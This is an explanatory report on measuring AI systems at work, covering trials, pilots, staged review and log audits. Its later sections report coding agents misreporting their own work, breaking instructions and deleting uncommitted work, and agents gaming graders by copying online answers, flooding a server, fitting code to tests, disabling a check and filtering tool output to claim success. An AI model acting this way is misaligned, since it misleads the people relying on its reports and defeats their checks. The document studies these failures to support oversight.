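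Workers took control of 65% of the chats that the AI had started. To see how well this worked, Wang and colleagues matched each of the AI's chats with a similar one from a worker in the control group, which gives weaker evidence than the randomised comparison. When a worker took over because the problem was beyond the AI's abilities, the chat took 19% longer than one that a person had handled from the start, but the customer was just as satisfied. When a monitoring program called the worker in because the customer was already frustrated, the customer's rating was 0.93 points lower and the customer was six percentage points more likely to return with the same problem. Workers also put less effort into these chats. They did better when they stepped in on their own initiative, which was usually earlier.

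The insurer's calculation for a supervised system assumed that staff redo a claim as well as if they had received it first. On Taobao, that held for technical failures but not for frustrated customers. The chats that the AI finished alone were 65% shorter, and their customers were no more likely to return, but ratings were still 0.86 points lower. Whether the lower ratings matter to the insurer depends on how many customers leave over an unpleasant chat, which a 17-day trial can't measure.

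Alibaba ran a separate trial of a tool that only drafts suggestions for human agents. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found that the tool made chats faster and better rated on average, but didn't change how often customers came back for more help. Among the best-rated fifth of agents, however, ratings fell and customers came back more often, perhaps because the tool disrupted how these agents handled several chats at once.

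### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR has run two trials in which people worked with or without AI tools. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one (METR, 2026). Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. METR says the developers overestimated the effect of AI by 40 percentage points on average, which means they thought it had saved them about a fifth of their time. A manager who asks staff whether a tool helps them can therefore get an answer as wrong as the AI's own forecast.

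METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

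The missing tasks are probably the ones where AI helps most, and random assignment gives a fair comparison only of the tasks included in the trial. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves 50% of the time on four of them and 5% on the other six. AI would save 23% overall, but if the developer holds back the four, the trial will show a saving of 5%.

METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some developers away. Developers who ran several AI agents at once could not accurately report how long each task took. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and found an overall time saving of 6%. The saving rose to about 20% when TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped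 the highest gainers in the sample. These assumptions favour a large effect, and TFD presents the 20% as a rough exploration.

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimate was that AI let them work three times as fast, but they put the increase in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed rises more than value because people can now do quick jobs that they would not have bothered with before.

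The survey's threefold speedup means taking 67% less time, against 18% at most in the second trial. Better models explain some of the gap, since the survey came several months later. The trial also understates the speedup because it lost the tasks where AI helps most, while the survey overstates it because it relies on self-estimates, which had been off by 40 points a year earlier. Survey respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown, although in a different group of people.

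Other evidence also suggests exaggeration. METR examined the seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. Two had public results that METR could see, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. The true gain for developers in early 2026 probably lies somewhere in the very wide range between the two sets of figures.

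### Losing the comparison group

METR's difficulty will recur wherever people come to depend on an AI tool, because a trial needs someone to do the work without it. Workers may refuse, as the developers did. The firm may give the tool to everyone, as Alibaba did the day after its trial ended. Or staff may lose the skill, as happened to the accountants whose software calculated depreciation for them.

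Comparisons with human workers understate AI's usefulness when the keenest users drop out, but overstate it when the remaining staff are out of practice, because the firm is then comparing AI with worse work than its people used to produce. The threshold for delegation falls with the staff's success rate, so a system that has got worse could still meet it.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, and trials in which it chooses the tasks itself. It could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so that nobody could hold back individual tasks, but even more people might then refuse to join. All of these designs cost more as AI improves, because a trial has to pay developers for the extra effort of working without AI, which METR notes increases over time.

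An employer has an easier solution than METR, because it assigns the work. The lender in China sets aside a random tenth of its larger second-time cases every month, so it always has human callers to compare with its AI. The insurer could keep sending a random 5% of its claims, or 50 a month, to staff. If the AI system gets 92% right and saves $16 a claim, the comparison would cost about $800 a month. It would also keep a few clerks in practice. Detecting a change would be slow, since collecting 600 claims would take a year. Starting early also matters, because the firm can't go back later to measure the staff's success rate from before the AI arrived.

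### What trials miss

A trial tests a particular system in particular places for a limited time. The table shows how long each of the main trials followed its subjects and how old the AI was when the results appeared.

| Trial | Role of the AI | When it ran | Longest follow-up | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gommers and colleagues | Supported radiologists | April 2021 to December 2022 | Two years | January 2026 |
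| Choi and colleagues | Replaced callers, for days or permanently | April 2021 to November 2022 | One year | March 2025 |
| Wang and colleagues | Handled chats under supervision | August 2024 | Seven days | May 2026 |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Replaced interviewers, but people decided | From March 2025 | One month | August 2025 |
| Tannenbaum | Replaced chat staff | May to September 2026 | 30 days | Late 2026 |

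Long follow-up and current results are hard to combine. The Swedish trial followed women for two years, so it provides the most evidence about patients' health, but it tested a system chosen by 2021. Tannenbaum's trial is recent, but it can't show whether customers come back next year, and before it ended OpenAI had already released newer models than the GPT-5.2 it used for comparison. A firm can partly check whether an older result still applies by running the old and new versions on the same held-out test. If the new version does at least as well, the trial's result probably still holds for what the test measures, but it may not hold for how customers react to the new version.

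Trials can also miss effects on people the AI doesn't deal with. If a hotel's AI agent sells the last room, a visitor in the other group can't book it, so the AI's gain is partly the other group's loss. Tannenbaum planned a separate analysis that excludes dates when hotels sold out. Similarly, if the number of vacancies is fixed, a firm that switches entirely to AI interviews can't make 12% more offers. It could only fill the same jobs sooner or with different people. Applicants may also learn what the AI asks and prepare for it, which would not happen in the first months.

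Most of these trials come from one firm or a small pool of sites. The job interviews involved one recruiter in one labour market, and the Swedish trial used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. Many of the websites that tested Javo came through Tannenbaum's own network. Large numbers of customers don't make up for having few sites, because results differ from site to site. Compared with having no agent, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10% on average, but the expected range for a new site was 2.3% to 17.7%.

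In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed experiments on AI at work and found that more than 70% used simple, well-defined tasks. Productivity gains were about 20% to 60% in controlled experiments but 15% to 30% in field experiments. Managers should therefore expect smaller gains in real work than in a laboratory, and should be wary of applying either range to complex work.

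### Time and money

A trial inside normal operations can be fairly cheap, because the firm already pays the staff and serves the customers. Alibaba's trial took a month, including two weeks of baseline measurement. The job-interview trial (*Voice AI and Job Interviews*, Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) produced its first results about five months after its registered start date. Trials cost much more when researchers have to pay people to work under conditions they dislike, as METR did, or wait years for the outcome, as in Sweden.

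A trial with 600 claims in each group would take the insurer about five weeks. Having experts grade all 1,200 settlements at $100 each would cost $120,000, more than twice the expert fees for the 500-claim held-out test. Counting appeals would cost almost nothing but would miss errors that favour the customer. The manager could combine the two methods by counting appeals and having experts grade a random sample of the claims that nobody appealed.

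The firm also pays for the AI system's mistakes during the trial. If the true success rate were 57%, the 600 claims the AI handled would cost about $74,000 more than if staff had settled them, and several hundred customers would receive a wrong settlement. A 100-claim held-out test for $10,000 would almost certainly have revealed the low success rate first. A trial is therefore worth running only on a system that has already passed such a test, to find out what the test can't measure. The manager can also agree on a rule for stopping early. Tannenbaum's plan called for pausing the agent at any site where complaints rose above three times their usual rate or the agent made too many unauthorised offers, which happened at two sites for a total of five days.

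## Pilots and staged deployment

A firm that can't run a randomised trial can still try an AI system on live work before relying on it. In shadow mode, the system works on live cases while people still make every decision. In a limited pilot, its decisions take effect, but only on a small number of cases. In a staged release, people check every decision at first, and the firm reduces the checks as good results come in.

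### Shadow mode

Suppose the insurer's clerks settle all 1,000 claims in a month as usual, while the AI system works out its own settlements, which the clerks don't see. When the two settlements for a claim match, the customer would get the same result either way, so that claim doesn't affect the choice between the clerks and the AI system. Experts need to examine only the claims where the settlements differ.

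If the clerks get 95% of claims right, the system gets 92% right, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 125 claims. The experts will side with the clerks on about 76 of these and with the system on about 46. The system is then 3 percentage points less accurate than the clerks, with an interval of about 1 to 5 points, which is within the 7 points the insurer can accept. The system's work costs $2,000 and the experts' work $12,500, compared with $120,000 for expert grading in the randomised trial.

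The insurer still pays its clerks their usual $30,000 on top of what it pays for the AI to do the same work. Each month in shadow mode also delays a saving of $16,000 if the system is as good as the adviser forecast, but prevents a loss of $124,000 if its true success rate is 57%.

The clerks must decide without seeing the system's answer. If they see it, they may adopt it, and disagreements will disappear even where the system is wrong. The firm also shouldn't count every disagreement as an AI error. Doctronic, an AI health company, compared its system with clinicians on 500 online urgent-care consultations, according to its proposal in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The main diagnosis matched in 81% of cases, and expert reviewers judged the AI's diagnosis better in 36.1% of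 the mismatches. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, so it is weak evidence about the system, but it shows why someone has to judge the mismatches.

Shadow mode can't show how customers react, because they never deal with the system. The system also can't ask a customer for a missing receipt, so it may do worse in shadow mode than it would in use.

### What real cases add

A limited pilot shows whether the system works with the firm's other software, which odd cases turn up, and how people behave when they use it. Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, run by Doctronic, had examples of each. The company had to track how often prescriptions reached pharmacies' systems. Some patients came back almost at once to renew a second or third medicine, which makes checks for drug interactions more important. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises state data, published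 by the Utah radio station KUER, in which the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September 2026. A test on complete patient files would not have revealed that the AI would fail to complete about three-quarters of requests.

A pilot without a comparison group can't show that the AI did better than people, because nobody knows how people would have handled the same cases. If 4% of an insurer's customers appeal against the AI's settlements, the rate might have been higher or lower with clerks. Last year's appeal rate is a poor comparison if the claims have changed or the pilot took only simple ones. The insurer can fix this cheaply by sending a random half of the eligible claims to clerks, which turns the pilot into a small randomised trial.

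### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah approved the pilot under its regulatory sandbox, a programme that lets the state suspend certain rules so a company can test a new technology. Doctronic signed the agreement in October 2025 and started the pilot in January 2026. A patient proves their identity, photographs the old label or bottle, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. The system searches a network of prescription records for a more recent prescription. It then either renews the medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

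Under the three-phase agreement, doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy receives them and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark.

The first results came out in May 2026 and relied on Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctors wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and the doctors thought it had been too cautious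 in 31% of them.

Together, these figures mean that doctors agreed with the AI in about 85% of all cases. The company has publicly claimed 97%, but that covers only recommended renewals. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and the renewal counted as appropriate if either doctor accepted it. No second doctor reviewed the renewals the first had accepted, so the extra review could only raise the figure.

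Even perfect agreement would be limited evidence, because the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests. The AI asks patients whether they have had the right tests. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of their critique in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Jaiswal and colleagues found nothing in public documents to show that the AI can see the results. If a patient forgets to mention a kidney problem, the AI and the reviewing doctor may both approve a harmful renewal.

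Doctors' groups raised related objections. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot immediately, saying it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote in June that agreement rates alone don't establish safety, and that evaluators should also look for important problems the AI misses. It warned that automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much, could affect the reviewing doctors.

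The state kept the pilot running. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was already safe because a doctor approved every renewal. That was a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it didn't address whether the phase could justify removing the doctor. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* noted that no serious safety incidents had been reported, but that there was also no robust evidence of benefits because most benefits were scheduled to be measured in later phases.

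The state later recruited ten volunteer clinicians to check the renewals independently, and the KUER data list 13 safety concerns in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. That would be about 2% of renewals if they reviewed 600, and a higher rate if they reviewed fewer. It is hard to judge how bad this is because nobody reviewed ordinary doctors' renewals in the same way. The medical board describes a renewal as a careful reassessment, whereas Doctronic's proposal claims that clinicians often renew without any contact with the patient. The state could learn how often each description is true by mixing doctors' renewals with the AI's and asking the volunteers to judge both without knowing the source.

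The state also tightened the rule for leaving the first phase. Each group of medicines now advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group, and the state must still approve the move, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is an improvement, because 250 safe renewals of allergy tablets are no evidence about blood thinners. But if the groups are the nine classes in the agreement's list of medicines, they need 2,250 prescriptions in total, which would take nearly three years at the rate of fewer than 600 in nine months.

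### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions. It treats only mild to moderate acne in adults, using approved treatments that patients apply to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The state's FAQ describes stricter review in the first stage, when two independent doctors must approve each prescription, but less frequent review in the last, with monthly audits of at least 10% of cases.

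The rule of three implies that the error rate is probably below 3% if there are no errors in 100 patients, and probably below 0.6% if there are none in 500. The table gives the chance that a stage of each size would contain no errors.

| True error rate | No errors in 100 patients | No errors in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |

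The first stage can therefore rule out a system that is wrong for one patient in 20, but it has more than a one in three chance of missing an error that affects one patient in 100. Neither stage can rule out an error that affects one in 1,000. These limits also assume that reviewers notice every error. If they notice 80%, the limits rise to 3.75% and 0.75%.

The FAQ sets two requirements for leaving the first stage. Doctors must agree with at least 95% of the AI's decisions, and the AI must not miss any "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that should block a prescription. A score of 95 out of 100 is compatible with a true agreement rate from 89% to 98%. The hard-stop requirement is weaker than it looks, because only patients who have a hard stop can test it. If 5% of patients have one, 100 patients would include about five, and a system that missed 45% of hard stops would still have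 a 5% chance of catching all five. With 500 patients and 25 such cases, a system that missed 11% would have the same chance of catching them all. Nolla could get much better evidence by having testers pose as patients with each of these conditions.

Mistakes with acne creams are usually mild and reversible, so an upper limit of 3% may be acceptable at the start. The same number of patients would be far too few for a medicine that can cause a stroke if taken wrongly.

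### When to relax the checks

A system can be good enough to use and still not good enough to use without checks. Let *r* be the cost of reviewing one case and *c* the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches. Each caught error costs *h* to redo and avoids an expected loss of *qL*, so reviewing every case pays as long as

*r* < *c*(1 − *p*)(*qL* − *h*)

For the insurer, having every claim go through a $10 review that catches 80% of errors lowers the total cost as long as the system's error rate is above about 3.6%. At a success rate of 92%, the system beats the 88% threshold for delegation, but full review would still cut the total cost from $34 a claim to about $22, so the manager should delegate the work and keep the reviewers.

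The error rate at which review stops saving money depends heavily on the cost of failure. If a wrong decision cost $40,000 and the other figures stayed the same, review would save money until the error rate fell below about one in 3,000. Showing that the rate was that low would take about 9,000 reviewed cases without an error, far more than either Utah pilot plans to check before it reduces supervision.

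Sampling then becomes the main protection, but it can be slow to reveal faults. Suppose an update to a system that handles 1,000 cases a month introduces a fault in 0.5% of them. Reviewers who check a random 10% will see a faulty case about once every two months, by which time about ten people will have received a wrong decision. Reviewers can catch faults sooner by checking more of the risky cases and returning to full review after any update. Under Utah's rules for the acne pilot, a severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure also pauses the automated route and restores review of every case, but this depends on someone recognising the harm and reporting it.

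Relaxing the checks can also involve changing the system, in which case the earlier results may no longer apply. Adam Oskowitz, co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune its AI to approve more renewals because doctors had often found it overcautious. The state's office said it was in no hurry for that to happen. A less cautious version would recommend renewals in the doubtful cases that the first version passed to doctors. Its agreement rate could therefore be lower, so it should go through the first phase again.

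### Reported and measured time savings

Many office pilots have no outcome as clear as a wrong prescription, so they rely on staff estimates of time saved. In late 2024, the UK government gave Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, to 20,000 civil servants for three months. Participants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day.

The UK's Department for Business and Trade evaluated a pilot with 1,000 Copilot licences over the same months. Staff kept diaries of the time they saved, and evaluators checked these by watching people with and without Copilot do the same tasks. Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better, although they saved very little time on emails. They made presentation slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. They analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately, although the diaries had recorded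 time savings on data analysis. The department's evaluation, published in August 2025, found no robust evidence that the time savings had made staff more productive.

The observed sessions covered only a few kinds of task, and AI models have improved greatly since 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what Copilot can do now. They are still useful for comparing the two methods. The diaries got some things right, but they missed a task on which the tool did harm, and a time estimate leaves out any loss of quality that a colleague has to fix. The software developers in METR's study also overestimated their speed with AI. A manager who runs an office pilot should therefore time a sample of tasks and have someone grade the results blind, even if most of the evidence comes from surveys.

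### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

In August 2025, news reports claimed that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had found that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots fail. The source was *The GenAI Divide* (2025) by Challapally, Pease and colleagues, from an MIT project called NANDA. They interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

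The 5% success rate describes AI tools built for a specific task. About 60% of organisations had evaluated such tools, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into production with what users or executives considered a marked effect on productivity or profit. The 5% is a share of all the organisations, so a quarter of those that reached a pilot succeeded, a failure rate of 75%. General chatbots did better. About 80% of organisations had explored or piloted them and about 40% had deployed them. According to the report, about two-thirds of external partnerships also reached deployment, which is hard to reconcile with a 95% failure rate for pilots.

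The definition of success is also a problem. A tool that saved staff an hour a week would count as a failure if nobody had traced the saving to the accounts, and the researchers measured returns over six months, which is a short time for doing that. Executives' impressions are also self-reports, with the same weaknesses as the British diaries. The researchers described their figures as only directionally accurate because they came from interviews rather than company accounts. Critics also pointed out that NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents and that the report recommended agents as the remedy.

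The figure is poor evidence of how often AI can do a job. It combines systems that performed badly with systems that worked but nobody adopted, and it reflects the models of early 2025. It also counts every abandoned pilot as a failure. If the insurer ran a pilot, found that its system got 57% of claims right and cancelled the project, the pilot would have served its purpose.

### Why pilots flatter the system

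People who volunteer for a pilot are usually keener on the technology than those who will have to use it later. Most of the Copilot licences in the Department for Business and Trade's pilot went to volunteers. Utah's patients also choose to use the AI, and those who are comfortable describing their medicines to a chatbot may give it better information than others would. A firm can reduce this bias by choosing participants at random from everyone who would eventually use the system.

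Managers tend to choose favourable sites for pilots, such as the office with the tidiest records or the most enthusiastic team. A firm with ten offices learns more by running the pilot in two chosen at random, or in the best and the worst, than in the first two to volunteer.

During a pilot, the vendor's staff are often available to fix problems within hours, and they may quietly handle cases that the system can't. Utah's first phase involved the vendor's staff by design, with Doctronic's own doctors approving every renewal and judging how well the AI had done. The firm should include the vendor's hours in the direct cost *a* unless the vendor will keep providing them, and it should have someone other than the vendor grade the results. For new proposals, Utah now requires vetting by state-approved outside evaluators.

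Short pilots miss harm that develops slowly. The medical board was concerned that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without a proper assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Doctronic's first agreement lasted 12 months, and the five months of results published in May could hardly have shown such an effect. A short pilot can also make an AI system look worse than it would in later use, because staff need time to learn a new tool.

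A pilot needs success criteria set in advance, just as a trial needs its margin. Utah's renewal agreement set no pass mark, and by the time the first results came out, there were several agreement rates to choose from, between 85% and 97%. The acne pilot's 95% requirement is better, although it should also specify how to count a case on which two doctors disagree. Before starting, the insurer could write a one-page rule that states the 7-point margin, the number of claims, who grades them, and what result would end the pilot.

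### The price of a pilot

A limited pilot, like a randomised trial, exposes real customers to errors. Shadow mode does not, so it makes sense to start there and move to live cases only when the remaining uncertainty is about customers, software or staff.

Full review can cost more than the service earns. Doctronic charges patients $4 for a renewal and $39 for a video consultation with a doctor, so having a doctor review each renewal probably costs the company more than the patient pays. If so, the company loses money every month of the first phase and has a strong incentive to move to the next one. This is a good reason for someone other than the vendor to decide when the checks end, as Utah's rules require.

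The firm must also keep its staff until the results are in, because cutting jobs based on an early pilot removes both its comparison group and the people who would take the work back.

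## Auditing the logs of deployed systems

After a firm relaxes its checks on an AI system, most of the system's work goes out unreviewed, but the firm can still examine it afterwards by auditing the logs. Unlike a randomised trial, an audit doesn't need anyone to work without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts among the methods METR is exploring now that its trials with developers have become unreliable.

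### What a log holds

A useful log of an insurance claim contains the instructions, including the versions of the model and the firm's rules in use that day, and each tool call, such as a policy lookup or a payment order, with its result. It should also contain the output, meaning the settlement and the letter, and any later outcome, such as an appeal or a corrected payment. Outcomes are usually stored in other databases, so the firm needs a shared claim number to connect them. *SWE-chat* (2026), a public dataset of real coding sessions, contains the full conversations and tool calls, and identifies which code the person wrote and which the agent wrote.

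Many logs also contain the system's own explanation of each step. That explanation is a self-report, so the auditor should check it against the tool results.

### Drawing the sample

The auditor needs a random sample to estimate how often the system is wrong, and a targeted sample to find the worst cases. At the insurer, suspicious claims might include those with a failed tool call, an unusually large payment, or a letter that mentions a document the system never opened. Suppose 100 of a month's 1,000 claims are suspicious. Experts review all of them and find 40 wrong settlements. They also review 100 random claims from the other 900 and find five errors. The estimated total is 40 + 900 × 5/100, or 85 errors, for a success rate of 91.5%.

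Pooling the two samples would give an error rate of 22.5% (45 errors in 200 claims), which is too high because suspicious claims are heavily overrepresented. Counting only the errors among suspicious claims would give 4%, which is too low. Even the correct estimate is imprecise. With five errors in 100 random claims, the success rate for the whole month could be anywhere from about 86% to 94%, which includes the 88% threshold.

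At $100 a review, this audit costs $20,000, more than the $16,000 a month that the firm saves with a system that is right 92% of the time. Under the earlier assumptions, correcting an error in time saves about $350, so 40 corrections from the targeted half would recover $14,000, more than the $10,000 those reviews cost. The random half would recover only $1,750. The manager could instead review 25 random claims a month and combine four months of results, but would then take longer to notice a decline. A program can do some checks on every claim at almost no cost, such as whether the ledger contains the payment promised in the letter.

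### What developers complained about

Complaints are an obvious way to choose a targeted sample. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) used them to study 20,574 coding sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. GPT-5.4 read each session and picked out 29,896 episodes where a developer seemed to object to something the agent did. A second pass discarded almost half for lack of evidence in the conversation. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 and judged 93% of those 200 genuine.

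Agents broke an explicit instruction in 38% of the episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27% and misreported their own work in 23%. In about 90% of the episodes, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort and lost trust. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting uncommitted work. These severity ratings are rough, because GPT-5.4's ratings matched the experts' on only 64% of a test sample.

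In 91% of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the developer had to object first, and the agent corrected itself in only 3%. These figures partly reflect the method, because mistakes that the agent fixed before the developer objected would not be in the data.

Over time, developers objected less often per message they sent, but misreporting made up a growing share of their objections, so misreporting didn't necessarily become more frequent. The increase in that share was also not statistically significant when Tang and colleagues looked separately at agents in code editors and command-line agents. Misreporting made up 27% of episodes with command-line agents and 20% with agents in code editors, so part of the overall rise may come from the growing use of command-line agents.

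The study also suggests checking related sessions after finding a bad one. When a session had a problem, the next session in the same project had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise. An insurer that finds a wrong settlement should check similar claims from the same week.

### Matching reports to the record

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, from November 2026, checked 1,221 of the complaints about misreporting against the recorded sessions. The researchers found the disputed words in each transcript, recovered the whole report and compared it with the user's request and the tool results. They kept only cases in which the agent admitted the error after the user challenged it. A later test counted as evidence only if it concerned the same work in the same state. This left 395 claims, and for 56 of them (14%) the researchers still could not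 tell from the records exactly what was wrong. The table covers the other 339. Its shares add up to more than 100% because some claims had more than one fault.

| Fault in the report | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "All changes are in place", when part of the page still had the old controls |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | 14 pending tasks reported, when the folder held ten |
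| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | A tool said to print no completion message in test mode, when it did |
| Evidence from the wrong place or version | 8.3% | New version reported "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a check on the old one |

In one case of overstated success, a user asked an agent to fix errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and reported that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent reread the routine and found that it discarded every block of commands, because each block began with a comment. The agent had made the change it described, so an auditor who checked only for that change would have accepted the report. Finding the error required reading the routine or running the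 program.

The 69.3% covers only errors that users noticed and agents admitted. Users may notice a broken feature more readily than a wrong number, so the true mix of errors could be different. To measure how common misreporting is, the researchers took a random sample of other sessions and annotated one report from each. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%, with an interval of about 33% to 42%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 57 contained three or more. Some errors were minor, such as a wrong count, and a report with an error can still describe successful work.

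An audit based only on complaints would have missed many of these reports. The 1,221 complaints came from a collection of 5,785 sessions, so at most 21% of sessions had one. The rate was higher in the random sample, even though only one report per session was examined. Both rates come from sessions that developers chose to make public, so they may not apply to work inside companies.

The researchers also built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims and compare each with the earlier records. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. GPT-6 Astra caught 60% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims, and 79% of those alarms were correct. The detector's true accuracy may be lower, because the human annotations used to score it may share some of its errors. An insurer could use a similar detector to choose suspicious claims,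 but would still need the random sample to learn what the detector missed.

Dealing with a challenged report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's running time. That time excludes the user's reading and testing, so it doesn't measure a reviewer's workload.

### Reaching the right result by the wrong route

An auditor can ignore the system's report and check only the outcome, but a system can sometimes produce the required outcome without doing the work. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a language model to search the transcripts of its own agent tests for such cases and had people confirm every successful one. It published the results in late 2025.

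In one test, agents had to break into software and find a secret string. GPT-5 found the string in online solutions to the same challenges in three cases, and OpenAI's o3 did so in one. In another test, agents had to exploit a particular software flaw and prove it by, for example, making a server stop responding. GPT-4o instead kept sending the server random data until it was overwhelmed. The automatic grader checked only whether the server had stopped, so it counted this as a success. On a set of 498 coding tasks, o4-mini passed five by fitting its code to the tests. In one of them, it disabled the check that raised the error instead of fixing the cause.

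Getting around the task successfully on five of 498 tasks would change a score by only one percentage point, but CAISI found that unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess the secret string on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts, though no guess worked. A list of passes and failures would record these as ordinary failures, so only the transcripts could show what the agents were trying to do. The models are now old, and the search may have missed cases, so the counts are weak evidence about how often current systems do this.

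An insurer could have the same problem if it tuned its system to reduce appeals, because the system could do so by overpaying doubtful claims. The appeal rate would look excellent, but the logs would record payments above the policy's limits.

### Crashes and the human baseline

Driverless cars can be judged by their crashes, a measure that is much harder to game because a crash leaves damage, often involves other people, and may appear in police and insurance records as well as the operator's own logs. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published comparisons in which its cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

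Much of the dispute over these comparisons is about the human baseline. Waymo's cars record every contact, whereas many minor human crashes never reach the police, so the size of the correction for unreported crashes can determine whether the cars look safer than people. Suppose police records show three injury crashes per million miles and a quarter of such crashes go unreported. The true human rate is then four, so a driverless fleet with a rate of 3.5 would look 17% worse than people on the police figures but would in fact be 12.5% better. Researchers also have to match the type of road, the city and the time of day, and choose whether to compare the fleet with all drivers or only with sober, attentive ones. An average that includes drunk drivers is the right baseline for predicting what happens if the cars replace typical driving, but not for deciding whether they are as good as a careful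 driver.

Severe crashes are the hardest to compare because they are rare, even though people almost always report them. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower.

The insurer's records are uneven in the same way. An auditor looks for every error the AI system made, while the records of the clerks' work contain mainly the errors that led to an appeal. The system could look worse than the clerks because the firm examined it more closely. The auditor should therefore include some of the clerks' settlements in the same sample, using old ones if the clerks no longer settle claims.

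### Gaps in the record

Even a complete log of the system's actions leaves out some of what the firm needs to know. If a customer accepts a payment that is too low and never complains, the later record won't show that the settlement was wrong. In 91% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found in the coding sessions, the conversation did not show whether anyone had fixed the problem. Recent cases have the least information about outcomes, because appeals and complaints take time to arrive. The insurer should compare claims of the same age, or a new version of the system will look better than the old one just because its customers have had less time to appeal.

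The log also omits cases that never reached the system. If staff send the system only simple claims, the log provides little evidence of how it would handle difficult ones. Some customers may give up before finishing the form. In Utah's renewal pilot, an audit of completed renewals would have missed the roughly three-quarters of requests that the AI did not complete. The auditor should sample from everyone who started a request, including cases the system passed to staff.

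An error in the input can leave a consistent log. If a customer enters the wrong date for an accident, the system may look up the wrong year's policy and apply it correctly. An auditor who reads only the log will approve the settlement. The auditor should go back to the original evidence for a small part of the sample, for example by phoning the customer or the garage.

The system's own commands can also limit what enters the log. In one of the coding sessions, an agent ran a program that checks code for faults but kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked". The one remaining line showed that the program had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error and showed that the program can print the same line alongside warnings. Firms can avoid this by having the tools save their full output to a place the system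 can't edit.

### When the audited party controls the evidence

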